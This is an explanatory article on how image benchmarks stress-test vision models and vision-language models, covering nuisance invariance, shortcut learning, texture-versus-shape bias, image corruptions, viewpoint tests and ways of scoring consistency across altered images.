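# What makes an image benchmark stress vision models: nuisance invariance, structured errors and controllable difficulty

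## What does it mean to stress-test a vision model?

Vision models are AI programs that interpret images, and researchers compare them by running them on benchmarks. An image benchmark is a set of images, a correct answer for each one, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. The best known is ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories such as "tabby cat" and "suspension bridge". Laboratories usually report a model's top-1 accuracy on it, the share of 50,000 held-back photographs for which the model's first choice matches the label. This is still the most commonly reported number in visual recognition papers, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*.

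A high score on the usual test set means that a model handles photographs much like the ones it learned from. It doesn't show whether the model can still recognize a dog on a beach, under a red lamp, or half hidden behind a sofa. Researchers build stress tests to find out. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) defines a stress test as one that pushes a system past its normal operating conditions to expose weaknesses, while staying within what the system is supposed to handle. For a vision model, that means images that look clearly different from the usual test set but belong to the same domain and keep the same correct answer.

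### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier gives an image a score for each category on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring category, so it can never answer outside the list. Engineers train it on photographs that people have labelled, such as the 1.28 million in ImageNet-1k. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass small filters across the image and combine the results layer by layer. ResNet-50, a CNN, is the standard point of comparison.

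An image encoder trained on captions has no fixed list of categories. It turns an image into a string of numbers, and a companion text encoder does the same for a sentence. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the best-known pair, CLIP, on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step took 32,768 image–text pairs, raised the similarity between the two strings of numbers for every true pair, and lowered it for every mismatch. To classify images with CLIP, a researcher writes one sentence per category ("A photo of a dog."), encodes all the sentences, and picks the category whose sentence lies closest to the image. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without using any of the labelled training photographs, about the same as the original ResNet-50. The full sentence scored 1.3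 points higher than the bare category name, which can be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has one category for crane the bird and another for construction cranes.

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text, as chatbots that accept photographs do. (Many papers call these multimodal large language models and keep "vision-language model" for encoders like CLIP.) Free-text answers are hard to mark because an answer such as "scuba diver" may not be on the list of categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual solutions: let the model answer in its own words and use a text encoder to find the nearest category name, put all 1,000 names in the prompt and ask it to pick one, or offer four options. The open model LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% when it answered freely and 43.4% when it had to pick from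 the full list and every off-list answer counted as wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o did better with the full list, scoring 75.4% against 70.9% when it answered freely. Multiple choice inflated the scores by an amount that depended on the wrong options. Replacing random wrong options with categories that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one lowered scores by 10 to 15 points.

Once every answer is a category, the arithmetic is simple. For N images,

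accuracy = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ,

where αᵢ is 1 if the answer for image i is among its accepted labels and 0 otherwise. Traditionally each ImageNet photograph has one accepted label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set and found objects from more than one category in a third of the images, so they accept any of several. With their labels EVA-02, a classifier, scores 91.4%, the largest caption-trained encoder they tested (SigLIP 2) scores 89.0%, and GPT-5.4, a vision-language model that OpenAI has since replaced, scores 77.6%. Part of that last gap may come from the marking, given how far the LLaVA-OneVision score moved with the protocol alone.

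### Why the score cannot name the cue

Suppose a classifier labels 95 out of 100 dog photographs correctly. It may be relying on the outline of the animal or on the texture of the fur. In ordinary photographs, dogs are covered in dog fur, so the two cues lead to the same answer almost every time. Another thousand ordinary photographs would not help show which cue the classifier uses. An image in which the cues disagree would help, such as the outline of a dog filled in with elephant skin.

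Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images of roughly this sort and reported that CNNs mostly named the texture where people named the shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the transferred textures also carried some shape and colour and filled the background. They instead suppressed one cue at a time and concluded that the networks relied mostly on small-scale shape. Both papers needed specially made images because accuracy on ordinary photographs is compatible with either account.

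A shortcut is a cue that predicts the answer on a benchmark but isn't what the designers want to test. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collect examples in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. Some networks recognise cows on grass but fail on cows at the beach. One pneumonia detector had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token in the image, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Shape, position or the number of white pixels would each have been enough to solve the task. The network used position, and it fell to guessing once that cue was removed.

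Fixing a network's design and training data also doesn't settle which cue it will use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the network's starting state and the order of the data. All 50 scored within a fraction of a percentage point of 75.9% on ImageNet. Across several fields, they found that models matched in this way can behave quite differently on stress tests. They call such a training process underspecified because it can produce many different models that perform equally well by its own criteria, and which one it returns is more or less arbitrary.

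### Nuisance, invariance and distribution

A nuisance variable is anything that changes the image but not the right answer, such as lighting, viewpoint or background. The same feature can be a nuisance for one question and evidence for another, as a lawn is when a model has to identify the animal in a picture rather than where the picture was taken. A designer can also turn a useful cue into a nuisance, for example by repainting every photograph in the style of a random painting so that texture no longer predicts the category.

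Invariance means giving the same answer when only a nuisance variable changes. A model f is invariant to a change T, such as dimming the light, on an image x when f(T(x)) = f(x). D'Amour and colleagues describe the natural test, which is to apply T to the test images, keep the original labels and see whether performance holds. Invariance is of little use without accuracy, since a model that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly invariant.

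Occlusion occurs when one object hides all or part of another, as when a sofa hides a dog's hind legs. It behaves like a nuisance only up to a point because, unlike slightly dimming a lamp, it removes some of the evidence. If the sofa hides the whole dog, there is no longer a right answer.

An image is out-of-distribution for a model when it is unlike the model's training data, so the same image can be out-of-distribution for one model and familiar to another. A blurred photograph is new to a classifier trained only on clean ones, but not to an encoder trained on hundreds of millions of web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses much stranger distortions.

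### Adversarial attacks and changes of dataset

Researchers also use the word "robustness" for two other kinds of test, and a stress test sits somewhere between them.

An adversarial attack starts from an image that the model gets right and searches for a tiny change to the pixels that makes it answer wrongly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first observed the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they ran the search by maximising the network's error. Formally, given a network f and an image x, the attacker wants an image x̃ with f(x̃) ≠ f(x) while the distance ‖x̃ − x‖ stays very small. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda that a person cannot tell from the original but that the network no longer calls a panda. Such attacks reveal a real weakness, and the same perturbation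 often fools other networks too. But the perturbation doesn't correspond to any everyday change in a scene, so a failure under attack doesn't indicate how well the network would recognise objects at dusk or behind a fence.

At the other extreme, researchers replace the whole dataset. They collect new photographs, or sketches, of the same categories and run the model again. Subjects, cameras, lighting and backgrounds all change together, so a drop in accuracy is hard to trace to any one of them. The new labels can also be less accurate. Volkov and colleagues estimated label errors in six test sets derived from ImageNet by looking at images on which two very different models agreed, and got rates 1.7 to 5.8 times the rate for ImageNet itself. Some of the apparent loss of robustness on those sets is therefore probably due to label errors.

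In a stress test, the designer makes a change that anyone can see and name while keeping the correct answer the same. Researchers disagree about which datasets qualify. D'Amour and colleagues include some new datasets, such as ObjectNet, whose makers deliberately varied background, rotation and viewpoint, while Sivakumar and colleagues exclude large dataset shifts. Whether the designer knows what changed seems a better dividing line than the size of the change, and by that standard ObjectNet is a stress test. Designers also borrow from adversarial attacks, as Sivakumar and colleagues do when they keep the edits that are hardest for a chosen model.

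### Saturation and the four properties

Much of the demand for stress tests arises because existing benchmarks no longer distinguish between models. The survey *From Structure to Synergy* (2026) reports that large models have begun to saturate general-purpose benchmarks. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes leading systems that have nearly tied scores but make very different errors, with some miscounting objects and others reversing spatial relations. This is a ceiling effect, in which the items are so easy for the models under test that all of them score alike. A floor effect also hides differences between models, because the items are so hard that every model can only guess.

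A benchmark's ceiling can also be lower than it appears. Of the 48,114 ImageNet validation images that show at least one valid category, 4,150 have an original label that the new annotators rejected. A model that always named something actually in the picture could therefore score at most about 91.4% against the original labels. EVA-02 scores 91.3%, even though it errs on about 3% of the images whose labels are sound. By these counts, nearly three points of its score must come from agreeing with wrong labels, presumably because the training labels contain the same mistakes. Gaining the last point or two on this benchmark therefore has little to do with vision.

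Blurring every photograph beyond recognition would make a benchmark harder, but it would only move models from near-perfect scores to near-chance ones. For the scores to separate models and also help show how they process images, a benchmark needs four properties: its changes to the images leave the right answer the same, its tasks require the whole image, its difficulty rises along a scale that the designer controls, and the models' mistakes can be interpreted.

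If the correct answer isn't fixed, a drop in accuracy may only reflect uncertainty about what the answer now is. Geirhos and colleagues therefore include a well-defined intended solution among their conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. They give the example of training on natural images and testing on white noise, which is a distribution shift but has no solution. Even with a fixed answer, changing the background doesn't change a dog's fur, so a model that recognizes dogs by their fur will pass on every background. The task must therefore also be one that no single patch can solve.

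The same paper calls for a test on which most current models struggle, and accepts that such tests go out of date as models improve. Including several levels of difficulty slows this down, because models that tie on the easy levels may still score differently on the hard ones. The older ImageNet-C has five levels of distortion, and newer work on vision-language models uses the same idea. For example, *Genesis* (2026) generates realistic scenes at adjustable levels of difficulty.

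Interpretable mistakes matter most for vision-language models, because their errors can have so many sources. *HumanSightBench* (2026) lists four possible reasons for a wrong answer: the model may have got a visual fact wrong, the wording may have been ambiguous, the model may have lacked background knowledge, or it may have reasoned badly from a correct perception. An overall score combines these errors, but the other three properties help to separate them. Suppose a model names a dog correctly with 40% of the animal hidden but calls it a cat at 60%, with pose, light, background and question unchanged. The designer can infer that the extra occlusion probably caused the error. The same error on an ordinary web photograph could have many causes.

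## How does a benchmark check that a model ignores what should not matter?

To test whether a model ignores a nuisance variable, a designer needs at least two images that differ in that variable but match in everything that affects the correct answer. If a model recognises a mug in one photograph, a second photograph with the mug turned or the lamp dimmed can show whether the model still recognises it. The designer then has to decide how to score the pair, and the choice is not obvious.

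### Invariance, equivariance and selectivity

Call a change t label-preserving for an image x if the right answer for the altered image t(x) is the same as for x. Let T be the set of label-preserving changes under test, for example eight rotations of the mug. Invariance to one change on one image extends naturally to the whole set. A model f is invariant to T if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every image x and every t in T.

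*Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi, 2024) defines invariance the same way. The equation must hold in every case, so one mug at one odd angle is enough to break it. Real models rarely satisfy it exactly, so benchmarks measure how far they fall short.

Some tasks call for equivariance instead, where the output changes in step with the input:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)),

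with t′ the change in the output that corresponds to t. If a program draws a box around a dog and the dog moves 50 pixels to the right, the box should move 50 pixels to the right as well. A program that left the box where it was would be invariant and wrong. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing.

A classifier that answers "dog" to every image meets the condition for invariance, but it would still answer "dog" if the designer replaced the dog with a bus. A useful model also needs selectivity, meaning that its answer changes when the object changes, so a benchmark has to measure both.

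One way is to put both into a single number. Speicher and colleagues look at the network's internal representation g(x), the string of numbers that feeds its final layer, and compute

sensitivity = E‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ / E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

The images x₁ and x₂ show the same object on the same background under two different transformations, x and x′ are any two images from the dataset, and E is the average over many pairs (10,000 in their experiments). A value of 0 means that the transformations don't move the representation at all. A value of 1 means that, on average, a transformation such as rotating a mug moves the representation as far as switching to a random other image. If a network gives every image the same representation, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined, so the network can't get a perfect score of 0.

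### Three ways to score the answers

Many benchmarks see only the model's answers. Suppose the designer shows N objects under K changes each, and let cᵢₜ be 1 if the model is right about object i under change t and 0 otherwise. Three scores are then available:

- Average accuracy is the share of all N × K images that the model gets right.
- Consistency is the share of objects for which all K answers are the same, right or wrong.
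- Worst-case accuracy is the share of objects that the model gets right under every change, or (1/N) Σᵢ minₜ cᵢₜ.

Two hypothetical models are each tested on 100 objects in eight rotations, 800 images in all, and each gets 640 right. Model A names 80 objects correctly at every angle and the other 20 at none. Model B gets every object wrong at least once, missing 60 of them at two angles and the other 40 at one, for 160 errors in total. A third classifier always answers "dog", and ten of the 100 objects are dogs.

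| | Average accuracy | Consistency | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% to 100% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "dog" | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Model A's consistency depends on whether it gives each of the 20 objects it misses the same wrong name at every angle. Average accuracy does not distinguish A's trouble with particular objects from B's trouble with rotation. Ranking by consistency alone would put the classifier that always answers "dog" first.

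Worst-case accuracy can fall but never rise as the designer adds changes. A model that erred at random on one image in five would be right at all eight angles for about 17% of objects, and at all sixteen angles for about 3%. Worst-case figures from two benchmarks are therefore comparable only if the benchmarks use comparable sets of changes. Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so they can give two different answers to the same unaltered image. Careful testers query the unaltered image more than once, or switch the randomness off, before they attribute an error to the rotation.

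### From painted toys to three levels of variation

All of these scores need images whose differences are known exactly. In 2004 Yann LeCun and colleagues built such a set, NORB, by photographing 50 toys in five categories (animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars). They gave every toy the same uniform colour, which left shape as the main cue, and photographed each one from 36 directions around it, at nine heights and under six lighting conditions. They used half of the toys for training and the rest for testing, so memorising the training toys did not help. On plain backgrounds, a convolutional network misclassified about 7% of the images of unseen toys, against about 13% for a support vector machine, the standard method of the time.

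In 2007, Hugo Larochelle and colleagues made four altered copies of a standard set of handwritten digits: one with each digit rotated by a random angle, one with random noise behind the digits, one with patches of photographs behind them, and one with both rotation and photographs. Comparing a model's error on the plain digits with its error on each of the first three copies shows how much each nuisance raises the error, and the fourth copy shows the combined effect of two.

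In 2008, Nicolas Pinto, David Cox and James DiCarlo made the case for testing this with objects. They built a deliberately simple model of the first stage of the visual cortex, little more than a bank of edge detectors. It did about as well as the leading systems on a popular collection of web photographs, but failed at the seemingly easier task of telling cars from planes once the cars and planes varied enough in position, size and pose. Most of the web photographs showed the object from a typical angle in the middle of the frame, so a model could do well on them with very little invariance.

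*The Neural Representation Benchmark and its Evaluation on Brain and Machine* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2013), from DiCarlo's laboratory, uses images of 49 objects from seven categories, rendered on randomly chosen backgrounds so that the background does not reveal the category. At low variation, every object has a fixed position, size and pose. At high variation, objects appear anywhere in the image, at very different sizes and from a wide range of angles. Medium variation lies in between. The researchers gave the same images to computer models and to macaque monkeys, recording from two areas of the monkeys' visual system: V4, an intermediate stage, and IT, the late stage that supports object recognition. The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against the complexity of the rule that separates the categories, so a high score means that a simple rule is enough.

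| | Low variation | Medium variation | High variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque area V4 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Macaque area IT | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Edge-detector model | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Best three-layer network | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Deep network trained on ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

At low variation everything scores about the same, with the three-layer network ahead of the monkey. At medium variation the three-layer network drops 30 points, while IT drops four. AlexNet, the deep network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, keeps up with IT and passes it at high variation. Cadieu and colleagues regard the monkey figures as current estimates, partly because they recorded from only a small sample of neurons and showed each picture for only a tenth of a second. The ordering of the models doesn't depend on those figures. The benchmark left out lighting, texture and occlusion,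 and Cadieu and colleagues acknowledge that the images look artificial.

### One nuisance at a time, in photographs or on a computer

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) wanted the same control over real photographs in *OOD-CV*. They searched the web for combinations such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman", looking for objects from ten categories with an unusual shape, pose or texture, or in unusual surroundings or weather. They then removed by hand every image that was unusual in more than one of these ways. Five annotators labelled 2,632 photographs, spending about 15 minutes on each.

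A ResNet-50 classifier that scored 85.2% on ordinary test images lost 16.0 points on unusual weather, 12.0 on unusual shapes and only 6.5 on unusual surroundings. For models that locate objects or estimate their 3D pose, performance dropped most on unusual surroundings and shapes. Zhao and colleagues cropped the classifier's images to a box around the object, which removed most of the context, but gave the models that locate objects whole images. They infer that the classifier relies little on context, which may be right, but the cropping could also explain its small drop on unusual surroundings.

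Nuisances are also hard to control completely in photographs. Snow on a car changes the light, the contrast and the visible texture together, even if an annotator labels the picture simply as "weather". Some combinations are also very rare. In *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the test set to 17,649 images, but only 12 show a sofa in unusual weather, so one more mistake on those images lowers the accuracy for that group by about eight percentage points. They added occlusion as a sixth nuisance by digitally pasting obstacles into the images.

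Speicher and colleagues built Transforms-2D, a family of synthetic datasets. They cut 61 objects out of photographs, applied 18 types of transformation, including rotation, blur, noise and changes of scale and hue, and pasted the results onto any of 867 nature scenes. Because a program makes every image, the designer can produce two pictures that differ only in rotation, which even a careful web search cannot guarantee. Real datasets also mix nuisances with categories. If most huskies were photographed on snow, for example, nobody can tell whether a classifier responds to the dog or the snow.

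That control allowed an experiment that would be very hard to run on photographs. Speicher and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same 30 objects. One network in each pair was trained on the three kinds of transformation that a later task would involve, and the other on three different kinds. They then froze both networks and trained a new final layer for each on 30 new objects. Having the right invariances mattered as much as, and often more than, the amount of training data, the network's design or the choice of training objects.

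The synthetic images are not very realistic. They are only 32 pixels on a side, and every category is a single cut-out, so the networks never had to learn that two different chairs are both chairs. Speicher and colleagues report similar trends on real datasets, which partly eases this concern. It seems best to use synthetic images to establish that a particular change causes the errors, and photographs to find out whether that change matters much in practice.

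### Invariance by design and invariance from data

Engineers can build an invariance into a network's architecture, or the network can learn it from training images in which the nuisance varies.

Convolutional networks, the usual example of invariance to position, are less invariant than people tend to assume. They apply the same small filters at every position, so when a dog moves to the right, the pattern of filter responses moves with it, a property called equivariance. In many classic designs, the final layers then have a separate weight for each position, so a dog on the left is processed with different weights from a dog on the right.

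To find out what the architecture contributes, researchers train a network on objects that always appear in one position or pose and test it on others. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments of this kind on seven classic networks in *MindSet*, a toolbox of image sets based on 30 findings from the psychology of vision. None of the seven architectures by itself enabled a network to recognize objects at new positions or angles, even when the only change was a shift across the image. People can do this after seeing an object once. But networks first trained on images in which objects turned at random became invariant to rotation, even for objects and categories they had never seen rotated. For rotation in depth, which reveals new sides of the object, the invariance extended only partly to these new objects and categories.

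*MindSet* includes datasets for repeating such tests. One contains line drawings that are shifted, rotated, rescaled and sheared, and another has 80 objects photographed from 41 viewpoints each. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 newer networks on other parts of the toolbox, so the result about architecture rests on the seven older networks.

Learning invariance from data is more flexible than building it into the architecture, as Speicher and colleagues point out, because each built-in invariance needs a separate architecture, while training images can include any change someone can code. Learned invariance depends on those images, so if a network fails on rotated mugs in a benchmark, the first thing to check is whether it saw rotated objects in training.

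### Viewpoint

Turning an object in depth is harder to ignore than shifting or dimming it, because the two images may share few pixels or even few visible surfaces. *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (Bonnen, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a benchmark based on a task from psychology. Each trial has three images, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of a different object, and the person or model must pick the odd one out.

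To succeed, a model has to match two views of one object and distinguish them from another object, so a constant classifier, which treats all images as the same, can only guess. Many of the objects are computer-generated nonsense shapes, so naming them doesn't help. The designer can make a trial harder by making the two objects more similar or the two viewpoints further apart.

More than 500 people completed 35,000 trials on over 2,000 sets of images. Scores are scaled so that guessing gets 0% and answering every trial correctly gets 100%. People averaged 78%, and the best model, the largest version of an image encoder called DINOv2, scored 44%. Since guessing gets a third of the trials right, a score of 44% means getting about 63% of trials right. CLIP encoders averaged 29%, and a third family, trained to fill in missing patches of images, did no better than guessing. A thirteenfold increase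 in parameters raised DINOv2's score only from 32% to 44%. In earlier experiments, people did about as well as the models when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second, and better than the models when they could look for longer.

That gap has since closed for one type of model. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) tests VGGT on the task. VGGT is a network trained on sets of pictures of the same scene, taken from different places, to predict the depth of each pixel and the position of each camera. It scored 83.0% and people 78.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. VGGT had no training on the task. The researchers gave it the images in pairs, measured its confidence in its depth estimates, and took as the odd one out the image whose pairings gave the lowest confidence. People were also more accurate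 on trials where VGGT was more confident, with 63.0% correct where its confidence was lowest and 92.5% where it was highest.

VGGT starts from the features of a DINOv2 encoder, which scored 28.5% on its own in the same study, so the improvement must come from what the network learned from multiple views. The improvement isn't quite evidence of invariance in the formal sense, though, because the two models were tested differently. DINOv2 encoded each image separately, and the researchers then compared the features. VGGT saw both images together and could look for matching points between them, so it may recognise that two views show one chair without producing a description of the chair that stays the same from every side.

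The evidence on whether vision-language models ignore viewpoint is more mixed. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), models look at pictures of a task being carried out and estimate how far along it is in another photograph. Most did substantially worse when that photograph was taken from a different camera angle, especially the small and medium-sized models. GPT-5's error in estimating progress also rose, from 14.6 to 20.5, although its score for putting the stages in the right order stayed at 89.4.

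### Corrupted images and vision-language models

Most of the changes so far affect the scene. Cameras, phones and websites also alter the image afterwards, by compressing, blurring or resizing it. ImageNet-C made such corruptions a standard test for classifiers, and *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, March 2026) extended this test to vision-language models with a much longer list. It applied 42 corruptions at low, middle and high severity and seven changes that are either on or off, such as mirroring the image, which makes 133 altered versions of each test. It covered 11 models with downloadable weights, from four families and with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, a general test of perception, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level problems with figures. Only the images changed, and the researchers switched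 off randomness in the answers for nearly all runs.

How bad an image looked was a poor guide to how much it hurt. On MMBench, averaged over the nine models in the main comparison:

| Change to the image | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Mild glass blur (as if through frosted glass) | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Heavy JPEG compression lowered scores by well under one point in the model families for which Saxena and colleagues list it. The largest losses came from strong upsampling, which enlarges the image and fills in the new pixels by interpolation, and from an elastic distortion that warps the image like a rubber sheet. Upsampling lowered every model's score by between 26 and 34 points, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Molmo2 losing the most. Glass blur lowered scores more at the mild setting than at the strong one.

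Most vision-language models cut an image into small square patches before processing it. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that, as a result, a distortion that moves pixels within and between patches could disrupt the encoder more than one that dims all pixels equally. Letting a model reason at length before answering did not help. The reasoning version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL lost 30.8 points under strong upsampling, compared with 30.2 for the ordinary version.

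The study also shows that accuracy can fall only slightly even when many answers change. A drop in accuracy equals the share of answers that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right. For strong corruptions, these shares were 6.3% and 1.8% on MMBench, and 4.5% and 2.8% on MMMU-Pro. Accuracy on MMMU-Pro therefore fell by less than two points, although more than 7% of answers switched between right and wrong. One reason for the small drop is that the images matter less on MMMU-Pro. Removing them lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points there, compared with 46.7 on MMBench.

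Saxena and colleagues use "worst case" in a different sense from the one above. They mean the single corruption that lowers a model's overall score most, so 34 points is the loss from one setting. The share of questions that a model answers correctly under all 133 alterations would be a stricter measure, and probably much lower.

The study's labels may also be wrong for some altered images, because it marks every one against the original answer. This is fair for blur and compression as long as a person could still answer, but the study has no human scores on the altered images to confirm that. Mirroring and colour inversion can change the right answer to questions such as which of two people stands on the left or what colour a car is, so a model that correctly reports what it sees loses the point. Some of the ten points lost to inversion and to the upside-down flip may therefore come from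 wrong labels.

### Perceptual constancy

Perceptual constancy, a related idea from psychology, is the tendency to see an object's properties as stable while its image changes. A white wall still looks white at sunset, a car doesn't seem to shrink as it drives away, and a dinner plate seen at an angle looks round although its image is an ellipse.

Constancy requires a model to account for a variable, not just ignore it. A model that discarded all colour information would be invariant to the sunset but could not identify the wall as white. To get the wall right, it has to estimate the colour of the light and allow for it, and to get the car right, it has to estimate the distance.

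*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 vision-language models on about 240 tasks, most of them based on photographs or videos the team had taken. Average accuracy was 72% for shape constancy, 59% for colour and 58% for size. Accuracy ranged from under 20% for some small open models to over 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, commercial models from 2024. It rose by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, but the number of parameters accounted for only 28% of the variation in overall scores. The link with parameter count was strongest for size constancy.

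Sun and colleagues suspect that models do best on shape because they can use simple geometric shortcuts. Prior knowledge could be another reason. A model that has read that plates are round can answer a question about a tilted plate without working out the tilt, but it can't learn from text how far away a particular car is. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models have constancy or only benefit from having seen many similar pictures. Testing them on a tilted plate that really is oval would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

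### When the answer should change

These tests assume that the change preserves the label, which depends on both the change and the task. A 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so when Larochelle and colleagues rotated digits through the full circle, some 6s became indistinguishable from 9s and no model could have classified them all correctly. Limiting the rotation to about 30 degrees would have avoided the problem. The safe range is usually wider for objects, since turning a mug upside down doesn't change its label.

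Other questions are about the orientation itself. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) shows models an image of some text and asks what it would read if the image were rotated 180 degrees. The correct answer changes with the rotation, so this tests equivariance. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right string about 2% of the time and the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B 0.3%. Rewording the question made little difference, and neither model got a single item right when the prompt told it to reverse the order of the characters and rotate each one. Both models are small, and the failure could lie in handling strings of letters as easily as in vision.

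Too much invariance can also do harm in training. Speicher and colleagues found that, under some conditions, an invariance that suits the training task makes a network worse at a later one. For example, a network that learns to ignore hue while sorting vehicles could then struggle to sort fruit by ripeness. The remedy that Saxena and colleagues propose, training vision-language models with heavy resampling, warping and flips, carries the same risk. Resampling seems safe, but mirroring images would teach a model that left and right don't matter, unless the developers also rewrite every caption that mentions them.

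People don't always report what is in the image. *MindSet* includes Edward Adelson's checker-shadow picture, in which two squares of a chequerboard are exactly the same shade of grey on the page, but one lies in a shadow and looks much lighter. Viewers who allow for the shadow correctly judge that square's paint to be lighter, even though the printed shades match. Before marking any answers, a benchmark designer has to decide whether the question is about the paint or the printed shade.

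## How can a test make a model use the whole image?

A classifier that recognises dogs by their fur can pass tests that vary the background, lighting and position, so a designer also needs questions that can't be answered from any small part of the image. Classifying photographs of everyday objects rarely requires the whole image, and two studies presented in 2019 showed how well a model can do it from local detail.

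### Classifying photographs from small patches

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a family of networks, called BagNets, whose features each depend on a small patch of the image, the receptive field, rather than a whole object. They started from ResNet-50 and shrank its receptive field by replacing most of its 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters. Each layer of 3×3 filters widens the receptive field by at least one pixel on every side, which 1×1 filters don't. The three BagNets had receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide, on images 224 pixels wide.

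For each patch, a BagNet computes a score for every category, and then it averages over the patches:

s(c) = (1/M) Σₘ g(c, pₘ),

where p₁ to p_M are the patches and g(c, pₘ) is the evidence that patch m gives for category c. The category with the highest average is the answer. The average comes out the same if the patches trade places, so where the ears sit in relation to the tail makes no difference.

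The largest BagNet used patches 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2% of the image, yet it had the right category among its five highest-scoring ones (top-5 accuracy) for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. The 17-pixel version did about as well as AlexNet, the network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. Brendel and Bethge also scrambled photographs to remove the layout but keep the local textures. VGG-16, an ordinary network with no limit on its patches, could have used the layout but had little need of it, since scrambling lowered its top-5 accuracy only from about 90% to about 80%.

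### Texture against shape

The other study was the texture–shape conflict experiment. A style-transfer program redrew a picture of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues used only source pictures that all four of their networks had classified correctly, so a wrong answer on a mixed image could not come from failing to recognize either source picture. They told people to click on the category they saw and did not mention shape or texture. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second before visual noise replaced it, so people got only a single glance. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) justifies the short exposure as fairer because it limits how far feedback in the brain can refine the first impression.

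The score from this test is the shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

"Cat" counts as a shape answer, "elephant" as a texture answer, and anything else drops out. People scored 95.9% and ResNet-50 scored 22.1%.

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the ImageNet training set in the styles of random paintings. They trained ResNet-50 and the BagNets separately on the original photographs and the repainted ones, and tested each network on held-back images of the kind it was trained on.

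| Network | Top-5 accuracy, photographs | Top-5 accuracy, repainted images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 23 points on photographs and by 69 points on the repainted images, so repainting made ImageNet a much better test of whether a network can use more than a small patch of the image. Training on the repainted images also changed the network, giving ResNet-50 a shape bias of 81%.

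Later models have moved closer to the human shape bias without this special training. Biscione and colleagues note the trend for networks trained on much larger datasets. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, so even its first layer can relate distant parts. The shape bias of vision-language models is less settled. In 2024, Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found that they could steer a model's shape bias from 49% to 72% by rewording the prompt. The rewording didn't change the images, so a chatbot's shape bias partly measures which of two visible cues it mentions.

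The ratio also doesn't show how often a model recognises anything at all. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested five leading networks on objects with conflicting textures, whose shape was shown only by the outer contour. The networks named the shape on 35% of trials and the texture on 27%, a texture bias of 44%. People named the shape correctly on 87% of trials and the texture on 56%. The same division gives people a texture bias of 39%, close to the networks', although people were two and a half times as good at naming the shape. The comparison is rough, since people were told to name one cue or the other and the networks were not. But even the networks' shape and texture answers combined reach only 61%, well short of what people managed on shape alone.

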